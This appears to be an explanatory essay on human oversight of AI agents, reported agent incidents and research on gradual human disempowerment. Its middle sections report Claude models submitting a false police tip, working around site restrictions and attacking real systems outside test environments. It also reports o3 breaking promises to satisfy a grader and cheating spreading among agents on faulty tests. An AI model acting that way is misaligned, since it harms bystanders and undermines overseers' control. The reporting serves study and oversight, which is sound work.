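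Some AI tools also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, while a group without help improved by less than 2 per cent. In *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026), AI mentoring supported disadvantaged students' ability to manage their own learning. The system was not allowed to give answers and had to focus on strategy and reflection.

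People may also do better with AI even if they would do worse without it. In a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, doctors with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) report in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at US veterans' facilities that received AI, and fell slightly at those that did not. The study did not determine whether doctors lost skill. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) describes an editorial warning that AI could hide trainees' lack of skill until the AI is taken away.

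Whether worse oversight leads to more harm depends partly on how quickly the AI improves. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 actions and an alert overseer catches 16 of them, so 4 get through. A better agent makes 8 mistakes, but its overseer has stopped paying attention and catches 2, so 6 get through. An even better agent makes 3 mistakes, so at most 3 get through even if nobody is watching. The middle stage is the most dangerous in this example, because the overseer has become careless while the agent still makes enough mistakes to need oversight.

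Mistakes should be weighed by severity as well as counted, because one deleted database can do more harm than a hundred clumsy sentences. An overseer who catches only the clumsy sentences adds little safety. The case for preserving a human skill is therefore strongest when AI can fail in ways that are serious, hard to reverse and difficult for other software to detect, or when people must sometimes work without AI.

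Mitchell and colleagues expect these conditions to persist. They reject the comparison with search engines, which people gradually learned to use sensibly, because a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, while an agent prompts them for permission to act. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. Their argument seems fair for agents with access to valuable systems, but much less so for an agent that sorts holiday photographs.

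Human oversight does not guarantee a good result. In one trial that Sánchez describes, doctors using GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent. Overseers can fail by ignoring good advice as well as by accepting bad advice.

### Helping overseers stay capable

Training people to be careful may not be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors despite their training in AI literacy. Mitchell and colleagues propose also changing the software and the working conditions, though most of the evidence for their remedies comes from older kinds of automation.

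One proposal is regular practice without AI. In an experiment published in 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy briefly returned an automated task to manual control, and people then caught more of the automation's failures. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI on some days, and their unaided detection rate still fell. Practice may need to be deliberate and include feedback on what the person missed.

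Software can also ask people for their own judgement before it gives advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs with about 200 people who were changing meals to reduce carbohydrates. People were less likely to accept wrong advice with these designs than when the software only showed them an explanation. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that optimises for user approval has a reason to remove them. Someone overseeing an AI agent could write down which files a repair should affect before she sees the agent's plan, and then compare the plan with her list.

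Limiting overseers' workload should reduce habitual approval. In an observational study, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional reminder they received during an appointment. The study concerned reminders rather than AI agents, but it suggests that an agent should not ask for permission at every step. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent act freely within set limits, grouping related actions for one review, and using software for checks that need no judgement. They also recommend removing productivity targets that reward people for approving work quickly. But an overseer who is interrupted less often may lose track of the task, so the remaining reviews need to be thorough.

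Rotation and breaks address fatigue. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its hand, to imitate a long radar watch. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour, and rest restored their performance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving overseers between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Reading an agent's plans is more varied than watching a dial, so employers would have to find out how long people can do it well.

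One way to test whether an overseer catches an agent's errors is to plant known errors in its work. An overseer who misses them could be given a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could also use such tests for surveillance, and that the share of planted errors caught could become a target. Overseers might then get good at recognising planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

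## AI agents trained to complete tasks

The way developers train an AI agent partly determines how many mistakes an overseer has to catch. An agent is usually a language model running in a loop. The model reads its task and chooses an action, such as opening a web page, running a program or submitting a form. Other software carries out the action and reports the result. This repeats until the model completes the task or stops without completing it. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice usually does harm only if somebody follows it, an agent can do harm directly, often on websites and computers that belong to people who never chose to use it.

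### Why training can favour finishing

Developers train agents by reinforcement learning on large numbers of practice tasks. Software called a grader scores each attempt, often by checking the result, for instance whether a program passes its tests. Such a check is easy to run and fairly objective, but it may not cover how the agent got the result.

Suppose finishing a task scores 1 point and stopping at a restriction scores 0. An agent that ignores the restriction can finish, but with probability q the grader notices and deducts c points. Ignoring the restriction then scores 1 − qc on average, so stopping scores higher only if c is greater than 1/q. If the grader notices one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10 points. Developers can also reward an agent for stopping and explaining the problem. If that earns half a point, the penalty only has to exceed 5 points.

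Harm to bystanders is the hardest kind to deter with penalties. The owner of a website that an agent damages can't complain to the grader, and the website in a practice task may be a simulation with no owner. If the grader never detects such harm, no penalty can deter it. Leonia's residents had a similar problem when Waze routed drivers through their town. However, developers also train models to be honest and respect limits, and those habits may carry over to cases that the grader misses.

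### The false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several kinds of unintended action that Claude took on real websites and systems. Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server and accessed data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

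In one case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a website that collects tips about unsolved murders for the Philadelphia police. On 18 July the model submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to find out. The company told the police on 7 October.

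The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained that they had heard nothing for months. The department said in a statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to the police.

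Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. This seems right for the false tip, since no detective spent time on it. But that was because of how the website handled the tip, not because of any precaution Anthropic took, and a more convincing tip might have got through. A victim's family could also object to a company using the murder as material for a practice task, which would be a complaint about dignity even if the tip had no effect on the investigation.

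Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Training that scores finished tasks could well produce this behaviour, but the behaviour alone doesn't prove that it did. The false tip fits this explanation less well, because there is no sign that anything had blocked the model. The assignment was risky because it had a model invent tasks and carry them out on real pages. According to a summary on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but accepts that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

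### Incidents in security tests

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

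The instructions about a simulation may partly explain the first four incidents. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked them, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide anything and no aim beyond solving the exercise. In some cases, the models tried to stop. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

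### Training that teaches models to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to do what they think the grader rewards, even when their users or developers want something else. This is normally hard to detect because a model that follows its developers behaves the same as one that follows the grader whenever the developers and the grader agree.

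The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leaders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training, from different points in one reinforcement learning run, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The team used documents rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

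Each copy then did a coding task that it could complete only by using a certain tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers' wishes would have broken the promise more often in the right-hand column, but the late version broke it much less often there. A second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern. The grader's influence on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code, also grew over the run, while the balance between users, developers and an invented EU law changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become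 more obedient to everyone.

The 9 per cent is encouraging because it suggests that a grader that rewards honesty can get honest behaviour. But the behaviour may then depend on whether the model expects a grader to check. An agent that behaves well only when it expects a check may harm a stranger's website if nothing suggests that anyone is scoring how it treats strangers.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

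Agents increasingly work in teams, where each can read what the others have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study whether cheating spreads in such teams. He gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. He told them not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

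When they worked alone, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke an explicit rule by cheating 7 per cent of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which described the measured value by saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Single agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that didn't receive it cheated in 4 of 68.

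Seeing a teammate get away with cheating had an even larger effect. In one experiment, Vaid varied how many accepted cheats the record contained.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected submission how to pass the faulty test. The timing of warnings also mattered. When an honest agent warned the team in its chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the record had already labelled it as accepted.

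Vaid also put one cheating agent into networks of 256 agents. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12 per cent. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the models' ranking may depend on the experiment's set-up.

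### From the laboratory to real use

Neither study measures how often agents harm people in ordinary use. Højmark and colleagues examined a single training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and the versions of o3 they tested lacked safety training. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in ways the team didn't intend. Vaid used released models, which makes his results more relevant to current products. But he planted the first cheat in most experiments and gave agents an impossible test every time. Real projects also contain faulty tests, but presumably not in every task.

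Other evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside artificial set-ups. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluator METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. Anthropic's incidents involved real websites and organisations, but most came from the company's own evaluations, and the security tests ran without the safeguards in its released models.

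The frequency of such incidents seems to depend heavily on what an agent can access and what it is told to do. After the security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. That is reassuring, although an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents. Many of the 481 million transcripts came from runs in which the model probably had no internet access and so no chance to harm anyone outside. In the British tests, agents had internet access and were told to attack a simulated network, and problems occurred in about a fifth of runs.

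### What developers of agents worry about

Companies that build products on these models also decide which tools an agent can use and when a person must approve its actions. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers of agent products. Before the interviews, each developer chose the three of eight principles that concerned them most for their product. Twenty-four chose performance and testing. Only three chose human, social and environmental wellbeing, where the researchers had placed risks to human agency and dignity.

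Each developer then ranked five risks drawn at random from those they considered relevant. Human agency appeared in two of the 35 lists, and one developer of a healthcare product seems to have ranked it first. Dignity appeared in none, but this may be due to chance, and the questionnaire defined the risk narrowly, as workers losing self-worth when AI seems better at their jobs. The choice of principles is stronger evidence that these goods rarely come first, because it involved no random draw.

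The developers mostly gave priority to risks that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users, legal compliance or the client's business. This protects safety to some extent, since a destructive agent is also a bad product. For example, a security team had flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete a root folder. But a company can keep its customers even if its product leaves users less able to think for themselves or burdens people who don't use it.

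Some of the 35 developers required human approval for risky actions, gave agents fewer tools or made actions reversible. Twelve described a trade-off between these protective measures and the agent's performance. Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to be someone else's job. All 35 worked for one company and had experience of addressing these risks, so developers elsewhere may pay even less attention to them.

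### Pauses, safety cases and investigations

Anthropic has suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations and says it is changing its training to make Claude less likely to bypass site limits (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The suspension protects outsiders during testing, but not from released agents, which customers use on the live internet because their tasks require it.

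OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has resumed this work and that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. It can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This could limit the damage from an agent that misbehaves for hours, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and an agent can submit a false tip in under 35 seconds.

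OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long used them for systems such as nuclear plants. A model now has to pass one review before OpenAI's staff can use it outside research, and another before release. In a safety case, a company has to state its assumptions, such as that a test environment has no connection to the internet, so that reviewers can check them. The value of a safety case depends on whether those reviewers can reject it. A case that considers only users and the company could also overlook bystanders, as the agent's training did.

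The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI law covers such testing. If they are right, its rules on AI models could leave outsiders unprotected during tests in which developers have switched off a model's safeguards.

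## The argument that society as a whole could slip from human control

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of society even if AI systems generally did what their operators asked. Companies and governments would replace people with AI one task at a time, usually for sensible reasons, until people had too little influence left to reverse the process.

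### The premises

The argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though not automatically. People steer them deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. These systems also serve people because they depend on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

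In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and you probably have the money because you work too. If AI does the work, by default workers stop being paid, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want.

People would also lose some of their deliberate influence. Strikes don't threaten an employer that has no staff, and boycotts matter less when the people boycotting have little to spend. Sharma and colleagues describe an intermediate stage in which people compete against teams of humans and AI. If those teams win business with work that fits human values less well, the drift can begin before AI fully replaces anyone.

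Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that killed all its followers would die with them, which has limited how harmful ideas can get. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas without human believers. An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", the moody personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about it online, the text entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies can now easily take on the same character.

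Each decision to replace people with AI can make sense to whoever makes it. A firm that insists on human approval for every purchase may lose to one that doesn't. A lawyer takes years to train, while a company can copy a trained model at once and pays no payroll tax on it. Students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to enter it, which makes it harder to staff with people. AI can also strengthen existing bad incentives, as engagement-ranked feeds strengthened the incentive to publish whatever provokes readers.

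The argument's last step is that losses in one area weaken people's power to correct losses in others. A company that grows rich by automating can spend more on lobbying against limits on automation, much as tobacco companies used their money to influence law and public opinion. Attempts to remedy one loss can also cause another. If the state replaces lost wages with benefits, people keep their income but depend on the state for it.

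In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable and GDP grows rapidly, while a growing share of the economy serves purposes that nobody chose. GDP is a measured value that does not measure who decides what the economy is for. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

### A state that no longer needs its people

In a hypothetical country with an output of 100, workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. The state taxes both at 30 per cent, so it collects 18 from wages and 12 from capital. Automation then doubles output to 200 but reduces total wages to 10. The state now collects 3 from wages and 57 from capital, twice as much in total.

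Suppose the government then neglects schools and hospitals, and total wages fall by a fifth. Before automation, this would have cost the state 3.6 of its 30 in revenue, or 12 per cent. Now it costs 0.6 of 60, or 1 per cent. The finance minister may care about children as much as ever, but she has much less financial reason to prevent the neglect.

The state has also needed people to enforce its orders. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A government with autonomous weapons would not need the consent of such people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people could give up authority over military systems in steps too small to notice. Human officials can also bend a cruel rule or refuse to apply it, though the Dutch benefits scandal shows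 that they can fail to do so for years.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with rentier states, which rely on income from oil or similar sources and so can ignore their citizens. The evidence on these states is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over time, found in 2011 that resource wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so good institutions can evidently survive resource wealth. However, Norway still needs workers, soldiers and officials.

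Some pressures to serve citizens would remain, most obviously elections, since a politician who lets voters go hungry can still lose office. But voters would get much of their information through AI, and politicians might rely on it to choose policies and draft laws. A government that refused to accept defeat would also have less to fear, because a general strike would not stop the economy and surveillance could help break up protests early.

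Courts could still order the state to pay what it owes, but they need officials to comply, and the Dutch redress agency has often missed the deadlines that judges set. If AI drafted laws too long and intricate for anyone to read, people would also need AI to find out what they could claim.

Ownership would protect some people by giving them an income without work. But property is secure only while the state protects it, and people who own nothing would have no such income.

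### Why this needs no rebellious AI

Kulveit and colleagues think it is not enough to make each AI system do what its designers intend, because people could lose control of society even if every system did so. In the usual story of an AI takeover, a system hides its aims and then seizes control, and developers can try to prevent this by detecting the deception, containing the system or switching it off. In an automated state where the tax software collects taxes and the drones follow orders, there is no hidden plan to discover, and a company that switched off its AI would lose business to its rivals. The loss of control is "gradual" in the sense that no single step is decisive, but it could still be fast.

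### Little influence now and permanent loss

People can have little influence for a while without losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) therefore represents people's influence at a given moment, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), separately from the probability that they avoid losing it permanently.

For example, suppose country A lets AI run its whole budget for two years, which leaves citizens with an influence of 0.2. But it keeps trained officials and a law that ends the arrangement, so its chance of avoiding permanent loss is 95 per cent. In country B, citizens have an influence of 0.6, but nobody can run the power grid or the tax system without AI any more, so the chance is only 50 per cent. Country B would seem safer if judged only by present influence. These figures are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not claim that anyone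 can yet measure either quantity.

Kulveit and colleagues class disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction, only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Showing this takes more evidence than showing that people have delegated a lot. It is also the weakest part of their argument, because they give many reasons why influence might fall and fewer why it could never recover. Their best reason is that past tyrannies needed people and eventually failed if they could not keep them alive, whereas a fully automated tyranny would not need people. Such a tyranny would require far more automation than exists today.

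### Whether people would notice and stop it

Most people's first reaction is that voters would not let this happen. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, takes a similar view. The returns from automation will go to someone, and protection against most kinds of disempowerment will have to be political.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher, develops this into a broader criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and "depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". Historically, people have organised, fought over new technologies and changed how they developed. He expects conflict to begin before the most advanced AI arrives, because people respond to what they think is coming. This makes an unopposed slide less plausible, but citizens could still lose,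 for example if the conflict frightens a government into automating its police sooner.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) answers that people may not notice cultural disempowerment, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. If AI changed what people wanted, they would experience this as wanting something new. The experiment on X gives this some support, since people kept following the activists the algorithm had shown them. But the argument is hard to test, because although complaints would show that people had noticed, a lack of complaints can be taken as evidence that the process is well hidden.

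The history of social media suggests that people notice, but slowly. Facebook introduced its news feed in 2006, twenty years before the Los Angeles verdict. Whether people notice soon enough depends on how quickly they lose the means to respond.

### Whether faithful AI could protect its users

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and the concentration of power, wrote the most detailed published criticism of this argument, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He asks why people with truthful and highly capable advisers would fail to avoid a disaster the advisers could foresee, when they could ask what was going to happen and change course. He also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned system might serve them better.

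Kulveit's reply, *Also very rough response*, asks whom the AI would be faithful to. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, its leaders may end up approving decisions they do not really make. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship. Kulveit compares leaders who only approve decisions to the British monarch. Medieval kings had a real say over customs revenue, but today officials collect it in the king's name and he has almost no say over it. Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly and gradually, since Charles I was executed.

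Davidson asks why office-holders would not see the change coming and adjust the systems' goals. The monarchy comparison doesn't answer this fair question, and competition gives a better answer. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both keep people in charge and 2 if both hand control to AI. If only one hands over control, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. A perfectly faithful adviser would tell each company to hand over control, because that pays more whatever the other does. If both follow this advice, each earns 2 instead of the 3 it would have earned had both kept people in charge.

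*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) analyses dilemmas of this kind, including when repetition can solve them. If the two companies face the same choice every year, and each responds to a betrayal by handing over control permanently, restraint is in each company's interest as long as next year's earnings count at least half as much as this year's. Davidson thinks such cooperation is likely, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. But each side must be able to see what the other is doing, and no single year's lead can be decisive. Both conditions may fail in an AI race. Dasdan rates AI as harder to coordinate than past arms control successes on most of the eight dimensions he compares. His theorems have computer-checked proofs, but these ratings are his own judgement.

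### Whether owners would keep control

Davidson mainly objects that income no longer going to workers must go to someone, by default the owners of capital. AI systems can invest on the owners' behalf, and governments can tax any wages that AI earns. He therefore expects power to become extremely concentrated in the hands of a few people, and considers this about ten times as likely as everyone being disempowered despite well-aligned AI.

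Kulveit answers that owners would depend more on the state to protect their property. Someone defending his position added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Legal ownership also does not guarantee lasting power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

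Davidson seems right that the argument is more convincing when applied to ordinary citizens than to the people who control AI companies and governments. He also accepts that competition and cultural change could concentrate power without anyone plotting to seize it. Whether a dozen billionaires are in charge or nobody is may make little difference to a citizen whose vote no longer matters, but it matters more when choosing a remedy. Wider ownership would help if billionaires were in charge, but it might not change a system that nobody controls.

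### Whether past automation is a guide

Over the past two centuries, machines took over a lot of work while wages rose and more people gained the vote. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) summarises the standard explanation, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo: automation displaces workers from some tasks, but new tasks can create work for people elsewhere. The adjustment can still be painful. In Germany, service jobs made up for lost manufacturing jobs, but younger workers bore much of the cost in lower wages.

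Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left more complex ones to people, whereas AI could eventually do those too. Trade theory suggests that people would still have something to sell, because even a worker who is worse than AI at everything can specialise in what she is least bad at. But the theory does not guarantee that she would earn enough to live on.

Wages could rise for a time even if AI eventually replaced all human labour. In a model adapted from work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before full automation. Workers in such an economy would have good reason to feel reassured until late in the process.

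### Economic models of autonomous AI

Economists often defend markets with the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. Under its assumptions, a competitive market reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. The classical theorem assumes that only people make choices, not the tools they use. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) extends the theorem, under seven assumptions, to economies in which AI systems also choose, negotiate and influence people.

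| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The rules settle in advance whose welfare counts | People disagree about whether an AI system has interests |
| Every right that affects autonomy has a price, an owner or legal protection | No law protects workers from constant monitoring |
| AI agents serve the people they act for, or the price reflects the difference | A shopping agent pursues good reviews instead |
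| Nobody can manipulate others' beliefs or wants without compensation or regulation | A chatbot makes its users dependent |
| Buyers can check quality, origin and liability | Fake certificates look genuine |
| Nobody can set prices, and people choose the best they can afford | One AI company dominates a market |
| A little more of something on sale would always make people better off | People already have all they want |

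The proof follows the classical one. Anything a person preferred to her actual choice must have cost more than she could spend. If another outcome were better for somebody and worse for nobody, its total cost would therefore exceed the value of what the economy can supply, which is impossible.

Perrier also sets a limit on the loss a badly aimed agent can cause. If its score for each affordable option is within €5 of the option's true worth to the buyer, she loses at most €10. For example, the agent might score a laptop worth €100 to her at €95 and one worth €91 at €96, and lose her €9 by choosing the second. A small error in the measured value therefore does limited harm, at least in a single purchase.

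The theorem concerns efficiency, so it doesn't settle who would hold power. An economy in which one man owns everything can be Pareto efficient, because helping anyone else would make him worse off. If an assumption fails, the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency, though the market might still be efficient. The assumption about manipulation matters most to the argument about disempowerment, because a market can look healthy while companies change what people want.

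*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) deals more directly with distribution. It compares policies in three situations: when AI is only a tool, when it automates some essential tasks, and when it automates all of them. It cites earlier models that predict a steep fall in labour's share of income as AI becomes more capable and cheaper to run.

### Jobs and government so far

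That fall has not clearly begun. The same paper describes AI's economic effects so far as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. Labour's share of income had already been declining slowly in many countries since the 1980s, so a further decline would not by itself be evidence that AI was the cause.

Studies disagree on whether AI is affecting employment. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in US payroll records a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or working hours in Denmark. The US result could be an early sign of displacement, but neither study covers the much more capable agents of 2026.

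Governments have begun to delegate tasks to AI, mostly in small ways. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion, and Albania gave the title of minister to an AI system meant to help with public procurement. The Dutch risk model was much simpler, but it affected people's lives more than either of these is known to have done. These cases support the premise that officials find delegation attractive, but they are not evidence that any state has stopped needing its citizens.

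### Indicators and remedies

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track human influence directly. They suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture and politics, they propose tracking how much popular content people create and how complex laws have become. The figures could mislead if they became targets. A company could report a higher share of human decisions by having people symbolically approve AI decisions, as in the Uber case.

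Their remedies include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, speeding up democratic procedures and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. They regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more reason companies have to evade it. A country that adopts such limits on its own may also fall behind those that do not. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

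Other proposals aim to share the proceeds. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends that governments tax the use of AI models before governments lose the incentive to look after citizens. Use would be measured in tokens, the small units of text that models process. Acting early makes sense, but a token tax would also make the state more dependent on AI for revenue, which is part of the problem.

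*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* also discusses universal basic capital, which would give every citizen a stake in productive assets. People who held shares in their own names could get votes in companies as well as an income, and a government would find the shares harder to take away than a monthly benefit. If a state fund held the shares for them, they would depend on the state to pay out, as they would with a benefit. Either version would be easier to win while governments still need people's work and taxes.

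## Proposals to build human agency into what an AI system optimises

Some researchers want to protect people's influence by changing what AI systems optimise. Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew made the most direct such proposal in 2023 and presented a version of it in 2024 in *Position: Intent-aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation*. Many developers aim for intent alignment, meaning that a system does what people intend and does not deceive them. Mitelut and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a truthful and obedient system can still change what people intend.

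Suppose a graduate is interested in accountancy, teaching and carpentry, and asks an AI assistant to find her a job. Accountancy jobs are the easiest to find, so the assistant mostly recommends those. After a few months she has stopped thinking about carpentry, wants only accountancy jobs and is delighted with the recommendations. The assistant never lied to her or ignored a request. It now satisfies a larger share of her wishes, partly because she no longer wants the other jobs.

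People have little natural protection against this. They feel pain when they are injured, but nothing similar when their wants narrow. Narrowing isn't always a loss, since anyone who learns a trade or gets married gives up other possibilities. The graduate's case is more worrying because she gave up carpentry without ever deciding to, and the assistant's score rose as a result.

### A separate score for agency

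In simplified notation, an assistant that only follows intent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

E[V(a) | I]

V(a) is the person's rating of the result, from 0 to 1, and I is what the person currently intends. E is the expected value, the average over possible results weighted by their probability. When the graduate's intent changes, the assistant scores its next recommendations by the new I. Over many rounds, it can therefore score well by making her easier to please.

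The proposal adds a separate, forward-looking evaluation of how each action affects the person's agency. A simple version would choose the action with the highest value of

E[V(a) | I] − λL(a)

L(a) is the share of her future options that the action is likely to remove, and λ is the weight designers give this loss. The following figures are invented for illustration.

| Action | Expected rating | Options lost | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 1 |
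|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend only accountancy | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Recommend all three fields | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

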